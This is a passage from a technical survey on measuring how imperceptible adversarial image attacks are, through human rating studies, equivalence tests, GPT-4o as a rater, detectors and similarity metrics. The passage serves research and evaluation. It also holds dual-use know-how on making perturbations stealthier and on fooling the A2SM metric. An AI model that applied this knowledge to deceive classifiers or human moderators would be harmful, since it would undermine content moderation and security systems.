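A second test in the same paper showed each participant 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, and about 30% each for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because participants had to pick half the images, the four figures must average 50% however visible the changes are. The figures rank the attacks, but a score of 30% may only mean that the other attacks' changes were easier to see.

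The share of clean images in a test may also matter, because people who find many altered images may start to expect them. In the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, four out of five images were altered. On a real platform, nearly all images are clean, so false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If one upload in 1,000 is adversarial and a moderator performs like the participants who had reference images, the moderator would flag about 125 of the 1,000 uploads, and the adversarial one would be among them 62% of the time.

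### SCOOTER's protocol

Fazlija and colleagues published SCOOTER in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It relies on paid online workers, this time from a service called Prolific, and much of its design guards against the sort of answers that ruined the Mechanical Turk trial. A session takes about 18 minutes and has four parts:

1. **Colour vision.** Workers read the digits in five test images, one of which contains no digit. A single mistake disqualifies them, because colour-blind raters could miss an attack that works by recolouring.
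2. **Comprehension.** After some instructions with examples, workers see six pairs of images and have to identify the altered one in at least five. The researchers made these alterations in an ordinary photo editor, so the training doesn't favour any attack.
3. **Rating.** Each worker rates 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, in random order, on the five-point scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real).
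4. **Attention.** Six more items are scattered among the ratings. Three are blatantly distorted images, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular option. Anyone who fails two or more is excluded.

These checks remove a lot of people. Of the 128 workers who started the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. All the workers had told Prolific that they were not colour-blind, but many never chose the option "I don't see a digit", so the colour test probably caught careless readers too.

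Excluding still more people made little difference. Applying a range of stricter filters to the first three experiments changed the mean rating of real images by about 0.04 and that of altered images by 0.015.

The raters were looking hard for alterations. The job listing asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard afterwards. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would presumably notice less.

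### How to show that a difference is small enough

An attacker who claims stealth wants to show that people give real and altered images practically the same ratings. The usual significance test can't show this because it is designed to detect differences. It assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A very small study rarely has enough data to do so, which means an attacker could appear to show stealth just by asking very few people.

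SCOOTER uses two one-sided tests instead, a procedure known as TOST. These start from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large, and the attack has to disprove it in both directions. Let D be the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones, and SE its standard error. With a margin of 0.2, the attack passes only if

$$\frac{D + 0.2}{SE} > t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{D - 0.2}{SE} < -t$$

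where t is about 1.65 for a large sample and a significance level of 5%. The first test rules out that altered images look more real than real ones by 0.2 or more, and the second rules out that they look less real by that much. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for D lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Four invented studies show how the two approaches come apart:

| D | SE | Usual test (5%) | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
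|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | No significant difference | −0.16 to 1.16 | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No significant difference | −0.03 to 0.13 | Passes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | Significant difference | 0.05 to 0.15 | Passes |
| 1.10 | 0.05 | Significant difference | 1.02 to 1.18 | Fails |

The first study could easily mislead readers. Its result is compatible with both no difference and a difference of more than a full rating point, so it supports no conclusion. In the third study, people see altered images as slightly less real, but the difference is smaller than the allowed margin.

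The formula also helps with planning, because an attack can't pass if SE is above about 0.12, even when the observed difference is zero. SE has to account for correlations among one person's 100 ratings and among different people's ratings of the same image. Fazlija and colleagues do this with a linear mixed-effects model that treats both raters and images as sources of variation, and they provide the code.

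The margin of 0.2 comes from their first three experiments. For each one, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and recorded each group's mean rating of real images. In the most variable experiment, the group means ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 around an overall mean of 0.921, so none differed from it by as much as 0.2. They also concluded from this that 50 participants per attack were enough.

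The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of real images vary from group to group, not how large a difference would matter to a moderator or a security guard. An evaluator with a particular use in mind could justify another margin if they choose it before collecting the ratings.

### Seven attacks, no passes

Across the six main experiments, 346 people gave 17,300 ratings to real images and another 17,300 to altered ones. The altered images were all successful attacks on the victim model. SemAdv is the hue-and-saturation attack by Hosseini and Poovendran, and cAdv is the colourising attack that tinted a car blue. The last row comes from a later, seventh study of an attack that computes its changes on several surrogate models.

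| Attack | ASR | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.518 | 0.487 | 1.01 |

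Every attack failed the equivalence test because people rated the altered images as less real. A study that is too small can also cause a failure, as in the first invented example, but here the smallest gap is five times the margin and the p-values for the second test are all close to 1.

Real photographs also got lower ratings when the altered ones were harder to spot. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the other four main experiments, and were less sure about the real images. The false alarms in *Hide and Seek* reflect the same problem. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better basis for comparison than the rating of altered images alone. For example, SemAdv's images scored slightly higher than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap.

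For Natural Color Fool, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings across 1,839 images. That is fewer than two ratings per image, too few to tell which images might have passed. The seventh study had only 108 successful images to show, so each received about 23 ratings on average.

The choice of victim model limits the conclusions more seriously. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4 levels. They reasoned that a careful operator would use such a model and that it would be a harder test. But a model that resists small changes forces an attack to make larger ones. Natural Color Fool's images look more garish in their study than in the paper that introduced it, and the researchers name the robust victim as a possible reason. The original paper may also have picked flattering examples.

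Their choice of photographs probably also made the altered images easier to tell from the real ones. They selected images that the victim model classified correctly with high confidence, which should be among the hardest to attack, and removed any with watermarks, filters or other apparent edits. The altered images may therefore have needed stronger changes, while the real ones looked more convincing than a random sample of ImageNet would.

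To see whether the results depended on the victim, the researchers ran the images through four ordinary classifiers. For each attack, they found almost no relationship between how real an image looked and how many of the four it fooled, with rank correlations from −0.16 to 0.08. They take this as a sign that the findings are not specific to one victim. But every image came from an attack on the robust network, so the question remains open. An attack on an ordinary network might succeed with much gentler changes, and testing that would require new images and new ratings. Until then, the safest conclusion is that these attacks, at these settings, are not stealthy against a robust victim.

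### Vision-language models as raters

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried a cheaper rater, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate one image at a time, from −2 to +2. At June 2025 prices, rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. In the table, GPT-4o "flags" an image if it gives the image a negative rating. Each gap is the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered images.

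| Attack | Share that GPT-4o flags | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |

Judged by the share of images flagged, GPT-4o looks useful for four attacks, mediocre for ACA and poor for AdvPP. This is a problem because evaluators most need help with the subtlest attacks. GPT-4o's mean rating for AdvPP's images was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's mean rating was −0.52.

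The gaps between GPT-4o's ratings of real and adversarial images are more encouraging. It rates real photographs very highly, at 1.81 on average, and even AdvPP's images score 1.31 points lower. It flagged AdvPP's images about seven times as often as real ones, which suggests a high threshold for flagging more than an inability to detect the changes. Its gaps rank the six attacks in the same order as people do, except for DiffAttack. Six attacks are too few to rely on that agreement, but the gap looks like a better summary than the share of flagged images.

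For now, evaluators can save money by using GPT-4o to screen attacks before a full study with people. If it rates the altered images far below the originals, people probably will too, and the attack isn't ready for a full study. If it rates them about the same, only people can confirm that the attack is stealthy.

*Beyond Generation* (2026) tested newer models on a related task, detecting AI-generated faces, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 was right about 78.8% of single images, and in a closer audit of the models' answers it reached 93.8%, against 58.3% for GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 became less accurate when it saw a real photograph beside the generated one, falling below the 50% expected from guessing. People in *Hide and Seek* did best with a second image for comparison, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model can replace people in a side-by-side test.

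*THEMIS* (2026) tested how well models could find manipulated figures in scientific papers. GPT-5 scored 72.7 out of 100 at identifying figures with one part copied over another, but only 43.5 when the added part came from a different image. Blurring the figures cut the 72.7 to 34.9. A model's verdict may therefore depend on whether the evaluator, or the service that runs the model, shrinks or compresses the images first.

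Neither result applies directly to adversarial images, which are altered in different ways. It is better to test a new model on SCOOTER's images, which are public along with the human ratings. At GPT-4o's prices, rating all 9,890 would cost about $16. However, a newer model may have been trained on these images. The attack may also fool the model doing the rating, especially if it targets vision-language models, as M-Attack-V2 does.

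### Stealth against automatic detectors

An operator can also train a program to separate adversarial images from clean ones. Such a detector may pick up statistical traces that people can't see and miss changes that anyone would notice. Panebianco and colleagues therefore treat stealth against detectors and stealth against people as separate properties, and measured both for four attacks.

The detector's reported AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.96 depending on the attack. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The images that people rated as least altered were not the hardest to detect, and the detector found only modest evidence of one attack that most viewers found very visible. This comparison is only indicative because the two tests used different images. On a scale of 0 to 1, the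 limit on pixel changes was 0.1 for the detector's images and 0.05 for the survey's.

The same experiment shows why a detector's accuracy can mislead. Against one attack, the detector was right 87% of the time but caught about 1% of the adversarial images. Its accuracy was high because it labeled almost every image clean, and most of them were. As with human viewers, a useful report gives both the share of adversarial images caught and the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

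An AUC of 0.50 also applies only to the detector that produced it. A different design, or a detector trained on more than the 150 images per attack used here, might do better. A service can sometimes notice an attack from the volume of requests, because attacks that query the victim model often send thousands. A claim that an attack evades detection should name the detector, describe its training data and state what else the operator could observe.

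## Checking automated scores against human judgments

An automated score can replace a panel of viewers only if it ranks attacks or images roughly as people do. The usual test is Spearman's rank correlation. It turns both sets of results into ranks and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each attack. For n attacks without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the metric and the human viewers gave the same order, −1 means the exact reverse, and 0 means no relation. A metric's score can vary widely depending on what the viewers could see and which attacks the test includes.

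### Similarity metrics and detection rates

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues correlated 24 similarity metrics with the detection rates of 23 attack settings (20 attacks, some with several variants). The table shows eight of the metrics. Higher PSNR, SSIM and FSIM mean a closer match, so for those three a good correlation is close to −1. SAM, which comes from remote sensing, measures the angle between a pixel's colour values before and after the change.

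| Metric | Beside the original | After three clean images | Image alone | Noise attacks only, after three clean images | Noise attacks only, image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| FSIM | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
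| L0 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

When people saw the original image alongside the adversarial one, 11 of the 24 metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with their judgments, but none did in the two conditions where people saw only one image. This is unsurprising, since all 24 metrics compare an image with its original, which those viewers didn't have.

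Noise in the human data probably doesn't explain the drop, because each attack received roughly 400 judgments per condition. The small number of attacks is a bigger concern. With only 23, the correlation of −0.82 for PSNR could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to −0.9, and the −0.48 anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.75.

False alarms made the raw detection rates hard to interpret, but they don't change how the attacks rank within one viewing condition. The attacks all share the same false-alarm rate there, so ranking them by detection rate or by the sensitivity d′ gives the same order.

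### Why a metric can work for noise and fail overall

FSIM looks useless for predicting human judgments across all attacks, but quite good among the 12 that spread noise over the whole image. BadNets, which stamps a small square into the corner, has an FSIM of 0.960 because most of the image is untouched, while PGD, a noise attack, has 0.783. People notice patches far more often than noise, so FSIM ranks these two types in the wrong order. L0 has the same problem, since a patch changes very few pixels but changes them a lot.

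An invented example shows how strong this effect can be:

| Attack | Similarity score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0.90 | 20% |
| Noise B | 0.80 | 45% |
| Noise C | 0.70 | 70% |
| Patch D | 0.97 | 85% |
| Patch E | 0.95 | 90% |
| Patch F | 0.93 | 95% |

The similarity score ranks the attacks perfectly within each type, but across all six attacks the correlation is 0.54 in the wrong direction, so attacks with higher scores tend to be easier to spot. A score like this can still help someone tune a noise attack, but not decide whether to switch to a patch.

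By contrast, L∞ is somewhat useful for comparing different types of attack, because patches make large changes to single pixels and noise attacks don't, but it is useless for comparing noise attacks with each other. Six of the noise attacks share the same limit and have practically the same L∞. CW has a slightly higher L∞, even though it is among the hardest attacks to see and changes the average colour value by only 1.2 levels, compared with 5.3 for PGD.

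Liu and colleagues report that the correlations were weak within the other two types, patches and changes to the whole picture. This may be poor evidence about the metrics. There were only five patch attacks, and with five points even a correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant. People also caught most of the patches, which leaves little variation for a metric to predict.

For noise attacks, the researchers suggest that a similarity metric could replace a study with people if the threshold is strict. A rank correlation doesn't supply that threshold, because it only concerns which attack is more visible, not whether either one is visible. Their detection rates give a rough idea of the threshold, and the researchers judge an average change of 5 to 8 levels per colour value too strong to go unnoticed.

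Even that figure depends on the kind of picture. Each attack's metric scores were similar across all six image collections, but people's detection rates varied. Noise was harder to see in ImageNet's busy photographs than on the plain backgrounds of synthetic digits. Evaluators should therefore recheck a threshold set on one kind of picture before using it on another.

### SCOOTER's six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues compared their human ratings with several automated scores. Three of these use DINOv2 features to measure the distance between sets of images. Fréchet Distance uses the same formula as FID, Kernel Distance is the counterpart of KID, and Sliced Wasserstein Distance compares the two sets along many single directions. Another of the scores, TOPIQ, is a full-reference metric.

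The table lists the attacks by how real people judged their images, from most to least. Each attack's number of successful images is its success rate multiplied by the 2,966 originals.

| Attack | Mean human rating | Successful images | Fréchet Distance | Kernel Distance | TOPIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 |
| SemAdv | −1.063 | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 |
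| ACA | −1.155 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| DiffAttack | −1.386 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 |
| cAdv | −1.674 | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.687 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 |

Fréchet Distance ranks the attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. It gives by far the best score to Natural Color Fool, whose garish images people rated lowest. Fazlija and colleagues call this result alarming and conclude that researchers can't rely on objective metrics alone. They see more promise in per-image metrics such as TOPIQ.

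The advice not to rely on metrics alone is sound, but the Fréchet result is weak evidence for it. Like FID, Fréchet Distance is too high for small sets, with an error roughly proportional to 1/N for N images. Apart from cAdv, the attacks with more successful images have lower distances. Across all six attacks, distance has a rank correlation of −0.83 with the number of successful images and a linear correlation of 0.95 with 1/N.

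Attacks that succeeded more often also tended to produce images that looked worse to people, again with a rank correlation of −0.83. Any score that improves with the size of the set would therefore have produced nearly the reverse of the human ranking, whatever the images looked like.

This explanation assumes that the calculation used only successful images. The paper says it used "all real and generated images" but doesn't state whether those include failed attempts. People rated only the successful images, of which there were 6,924 in total, which suggests that the metrics used the same images.

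Density and coverage, two other scores in the same table, complicate this. Both use a neighbourhood around each original image that extends to its fifth-nearest other original. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that an altered image falls into, divided by five, and coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one altered image. AdvPP's density of 1.394 means that each altered image falls into about seven neighbourhoods on average. Its 241 successful images could then reach at most 1,680 of the 2,966 neighbourhoods, or 57%, but the paper lists a coverage of 98.3%. The figures for SemAdv are also inconsistent.

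So these two scores, at least, can't have come from comparing 241 altered images with all 2,966 originals. Perhaps the program drew equal numbers from both sets for the neighbourhood scores only, and the set-size explanation of Fréchet Distance still holds. But if the calculation included failed attempts, or used only the originals of the successful images, much of the size bias would disappear and the reversal would be stronger evidence. The close fit with 1/N makes the first possibility more likely. Since the images are public, anyone could test this by scoring 241 images from each attack against the originals they were made from.

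Kernel Distance is less affected by the size bias, so it is a fairer test of distribution-level scores. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the paper's figures, where a positive value means agreement with people. The second column uses the mean rating of the altered images, and the third uses the gap between the ratings of real and altered images. The combined score is a points system that Fazlija and colleagues applied to eight automated scores, including those in the first four rows.

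| Score | Agreement with mean rating | Agreement with rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Distance | −1.00 | −0.94 |
| Kernel Distance | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Sliced Wasserstein Distance | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| TOPIQ | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Combined score | −0.55 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4o's mean rating | 0.77 | 0.83 |

TOPIQ does much better than Fréchet Distance but no better than Kernel Distance, so these results don't show that per-image metrics beat distribution-level ones. They also don't show that either kind works, because they cover only six attacks. Two random orderings of six would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.43, positive or negative, about 42% of the time. The two human rankings differ only in the order of SemAdv and ACA, but that swap cuts TOPIQ's correlation from 0.37 to 0.09.

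Fréchet Distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. This is unlikely to be chance, since only one of the 720 possible orderings is an exact reversal, but its cause is uncertain. GPT-4o's ratings come closest to the human order, but with only six attacks, their rank correlation of 0.83 just misses significance.

### Fifteen metrics, image by image

Comparing individual images avoids the problem of having too few attacks to compare. In an appendix, Fazlija and colleagues correlate 15 full-reference metrics with the mean rating of each altered image, separately for each attack. They reverse the sign for metrics where a lower score is better, so a positive correlation always means agreement with human ratings. The second column shows the mean number of ratings per rated image.

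| Attack | Ratings per image | Best metric | TOPIQ | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | −0.057 | VIF, −0.087 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | 0.127 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

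TOPIQ is the best of the 15 metrics for four attacks, but it exceeds 0.3 only for SemAdv. The researchers conclude that no existing full-reference metric is a reliable proxy for human judgments of imperceptibility.

Some of these correlations could hardly have been high, because an average of one or two ratings is a poor estimate of how real an image looks to people in general. If two people's ratings of the same image correlate at 0.2, even a metric that perfectly predicted the average rating of a huge crowd would reach only about 0.54 for Natural Color Fool. For AdvPP, which has ten ratings per image, it could reach about 0.85. The 0.2 is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how well raters agreed on individual images. Still, the low correlations for Natural Color Fool, DiffAttack and ACA are clearly weaker evidence against the metrics than the one for AdvPP.

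On AdvPP's images, the best of the 15 metrics reached a correlation of 0.097 with human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero with 241 images. This result is hard to excuse because AdvPP's images have the most ratings and people found them the most convincing, so they are the images on which an evaluator would most want a metric to help.

The SemAdv results show that a metric can detect some differences when the images vary enough. SemAdv shifts colours randomly, so some of its images probably look almost normal and others absurd. SSIM did worst on these images, possibly because it is often computed without colour.

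The raters saw the altered image without the original beside it, as in the single-image conditions of *Hide and Seek*, which puts full-reference metrics at a disadvantage. Neither study compared no-reference metrics such as NIQE and BRISQUE with its human data, but SCOOTER's public ratings would make this comparison easy.

### A metric trained on adversarial images

Most similarity metrics come from research on blur, compression and other ordinary damage. In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues built one for adversarial images. It covers only norm-bounded attacks and compares each image with its original, so it measures whether the changes are visible, not whether the image looks authentic.

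They first collected human scores. They ran twelve attacks at various strengths against Inception-v3, using 400 photographs, and produced 10,586 successful adversarial images. Sixty people took part, and each image received scores from 15 of them. Participants saw the original and the altered image side by side for five seconds. If they could see a difference, they scored how annoying it was from 0 to just under 80.

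If the difference wasn't visible, the observer opened a grey map of the pixel differences and amplified it step by step. A difference that became visible at 5 times its real strength scored 80, at 10 times 85, at 15 times 90 and at 20 times 95. A difference still invisible at 20 times scored 100. The standard scale in image-quality research has only one grade for all invisible differences, so this procedure can separate attacks that would otherwise tie.

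But above 80, the score measures the size of the grey-level differences rather than what people see in the picture. This favours any metric based on pixel differences. The map also can't show a colour change that leaves the grey level the same. An evaluator who only needs to know whether people notice a change can ignore the distinctions above 80.

The metric, called A2SM, runs both images through two networks trained on ImageNet and compares their activations. It scores each patch of the image and then takes a weighted average:

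$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the predicted score of patch i and $a_i$ is a learned weight. Before this step, the network adjusts the differences according to how strongly the attack changed each patch and how important the patch is in the original image. The adjustment for importance assumes that noise on a face bothers people more than noise on a wall.

A2SM learned from 60% of the photographs, and the researchers tested it on another 20%:

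| Metric | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.657 |
| SSIM | 0.827 |
| PSNR | 0.885 |
| L2 | 0.885 |
| AHIQ, a learned metric, with its published weights | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on the new scores | 0.972 |
| A2SM without its two patch-adjustment modules | 0.970 |
| A2SM | 0.978 |

L∞ does far better here than among the noise attacks in *Hide and Seek* because this collection includes the same attack at limits from about 1 to 20 levels. PSNR already matches human judgments well when people compare images side by side, as it did in *Hide and Seek*, but it still misranks some images from different types of attack. For example, it rated an FGSM image (28.35 dB) above one from an attack that shifts pixels (27.36 dB), while people scored them 0.33 and 0.58 out of 1. A2SM scored them 0.32 and 0.55.

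Most of A2SM's advantage seems to come from its training data. Retraining raised AHIQ from 0.457 to 0.972, only 0.006 below A2SM. When trained on TID2013, a collection of images with ordinary distortions, A2SM reached 0.875 on the adversarial images, slightly below PSNR. The human scores may therefore be a more useful contribution than the network.

A2SM was tested on new photographs, but the same twelve attacks produced both the training and test images. The 0.978 result therefore shows only that the metric can score new pictures from familiar attacks, whereas people usually run evaluations to test a new attack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue from sample images that the choice of victim changes the noise pattern much less than the choice of attack does. If so, new attacks are a greater risk to A2SM's accuracy than new victims.

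A2SM is also easy to fool. Further changing pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, just over one level in an 8-bit image, raised its score by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, depending on how noisy the image already was. The researchers therefore recommend A2SM only for judging finished images and advise attackers to use traditional metrics while making the images.

All of these results come from the team that built the metric. A more demanding test would exclude all images of one attack from training, predict that attack's scores, and repeat this for each of the twelve attacks. Testing the finished metric on another group's images and ratings would be even better.

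## Comparing attacks on success and similarity together

Ranking two attacks requires both success rate and similarity, because an attacker can usually give up some similarity for a higher success rate by changing one setting, such as the pixel limit. Real attacks lie between two extremes: returning every photograph unchanged, which gives perfect similarity and a success rate of zero, and swapping each photograph for a picture of something else, which fools the classifier almost every time but preserves nothing of the original.

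Sometimes one attack dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found such a case on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. When an attack that changes pixel values could also shift pixels slightly, both the classifier's accuracy and the LPIPS distance fell. More often, one attack succeeds more and the other stays closer to the originals. The evaluator then has to hold one measure fixed.

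### Similarity at equal success

To compare similarity at equal success, the evaluator adjusts each attack's strength until the success rates match, ideally using photographs outside the test set. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) does this for two variants of FGSM. SSA-FGSM puts larger changes in regions where the eye is less likely to notice them, and FSA-FGSM puts them in spatial frequencies the eye is less likely to notice.

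| Attack | Average ASR | FSIMc (higher is better) | NIQE (lower is better) | Mean opinion score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8% | 0.762 | 3.002 | 1.79 |
| SSA-FGSM | 27.8% | 0.814 | 2.664 | 2.88 |
| FSA-FGSM | 29.8% | 0.915 | 1.560 | 3.79 |

The opinion scores come from ten volunteers, who saw each altered image beside its original for two seconds. They rated 50 images per attack. A score of 4 meant "slight perceptual distortion", so even the best attack was visible on average. It still scored much better than FGSM.

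The success rates match only on average over six victim models. FSA-FGSM fooled one adversarially trained victim 36.4% of the time, against 18.1% for FGSM, but it did worse on an ordinary ResNet-101 (28.4% against 33.2%). To match FGSM on ResNet-101, FSA-FGSM would have to run at a higher strength, which would reduce its advantage in quality.

Even when attacks have equal success rates, their ranking can also depend on which similarity or quality score is used. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, compared several transfer attacks at a success rate of about 63%. CAME had a slightly better LPIPS than TESSER (0.156 against 0.162), but TESSER had the better NIQE (5.32 against 6.40). Both clearly beat PS Attack, which had an LPIPS of 0.320 and a NIQE of 8.23.

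### Success at equal similarity

The opposite comparison is to fix the similarity and measure how often each attack succeeds. *Perception Improvement for Free* also reports this comparison, shrinking FGSM's pixel limit until its FSIMc matched each variant's. FSA-FGSM then succeeded 10.1 percentage points more often than FGSM, and SSA-FGSM only 1.9 points more often.

The same SSA-FGSM had raised the opinion score by more than a full point at equal success. The two results are consistent because a small cut in FGSM's success rate greatly increases similarity. A paper that reports only one of the two comparisons can make the same improvement look large or trivial.

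*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports a much larger gap. Its attack alters a latent code computed with a ResNet-50 surrogate and fooled DenseNet-121 100% of the time with an SSIM of 0.781. A traditional pixel attack with a limit of 8 levels had almost the same SSIM, 0.788, but succeeded 15.35% of the time. Raising the limit to 16 levels increased the success rate to only 43.38% and cut the SSIM to 0.603.

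That is strong evidence that the latent attack transfers better at this SSIM, at least to this victim model. It is weaker evidence that the two sets of images look equally close to their originals, because the latent attack concentrates its changes on the main subject, and mean SSIM can understate local damage.

Two attacks that match on one metric may differ on another. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the first version of their comparison of 23 attacks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the RFA attack had a better SSIM than PGD (0.751 against 0.714) but a worse LPIPS (0.226 against 0.175) and a worse PSNR (24.5 dB against 28.1). Matching the two on SSIM would let RFA make even larger changes, while matching them on LPIPS would force it to make smaller ones. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with a second metric.

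For attacks with no convenient setting to adjust, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests choosing and stating a distortion threshold, then counting every adversarial image beyond it as a failure. This needs only the individual images' scores, so it doesn't require rerunning the attack.

### The full trade-off curve

A single matched point may not represent an attack's behaviour at other strengths. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, ran two transfer attacks, MI-FGSM and DIM, at four pixel limits. These are the results with ResNet-101 as the victim:

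| Pixel limit | MI-FGSM: ASR | MI-FGSM: SSIM | DIM: ASR | DIM: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 32.3% | 0.987 | 29.6% | 0.979 |
| 4 levels | 58.5% | 0.958 | 66.9% | 0.927 |
| 8 levels | 80.2% | 0.872 | 91.1% | 0.794 |
| 16 levels | 92.2% | 0.686 | 97.4% | 0.585 |

At every limit above 2 levels, DIM succeeds more often and MI-FGSM has the better SSIM, so comparing them row by row doesn't show which is better overall. Plotting success against SSIM and joining the points gives two curves that cross at a success rate of about 82%. At equal success, MI-FGSM has the better SSIM below that rate and DIM has the better SSIM above it. At 91% success, DIM's SSIM is 0.79 and MI-FGSM's would be about 0.70. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because MI-FGSM used three surrogate models and DIM used one, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't pick a single matching point after seeing the results.

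Dai and colleagues used such curves to challenge Zhao and colleagues' finding that nearly all transfer attacks looked worse than plain PGD at a limit of 16 levels. In the newer experiments, PGD succeeded only about 32% of the time at that limit. The stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller limits, where they scored better than PGD on the reported quality metrics. Much of PGD's apparent stealth therefore came from its weakness as an attack. Along any one attack's curve, though, similarity still falls as success rises.

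The 32% is an average over seven victim models and the surrogate. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its success rate on the seven victims was about 22%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judgments, so the result covers only automated scores.

Curves also help to distinguish a better attack from one that is only weaker. Dai and colleagues propose a modification, ST, that penalises the largest pixel change and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. Applied to MI-FGSM, it lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198. A smaller pixel limit could also lower MI-FGSM's LPIPS, but it would reduce its success rate. With ST, the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%, and the modified attack's curve lay on the better side of MI-FGSM's over the whole range from 2 to 32 levels.

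The measured size of an improvement can depend on the metric. Yang and colleagues added SSIM to the objective of MI-FGSM. Their version succeeded 83.7% of the time against ResNet-101, compared with 80.2% for the ordinary version at 8 levels. The shortfall from a perfect SSIM fell by about 80%, from 0.128 to 0.026, but LPIPS fell by only about 10%, from 0.255 to 0.228. Both metrics improved, but SSIM exaggerates the gain because the attack optimised for it.

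All these curves plot the average similarity at each setting, which can hide badly damaged images. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) builds its curve from individual images. The curves in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* do the same, but they set a maximum distortion rather than a minimum SSIM. An evaluator who needs every image to stay above an SSIM of 0.9 can read the usable success rate directly from the 2021 paper's curve.

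Human judgments can also supply the similarity axis. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) plots success rates against human detection rates. No attack was both 100% successful and reliably imperceptible. The best, Bandits, reached 99.8% success with a detection rate of 54%, which should be read alongside the false-alarm rate.

### One number for both: the Similarity-Delta Measure

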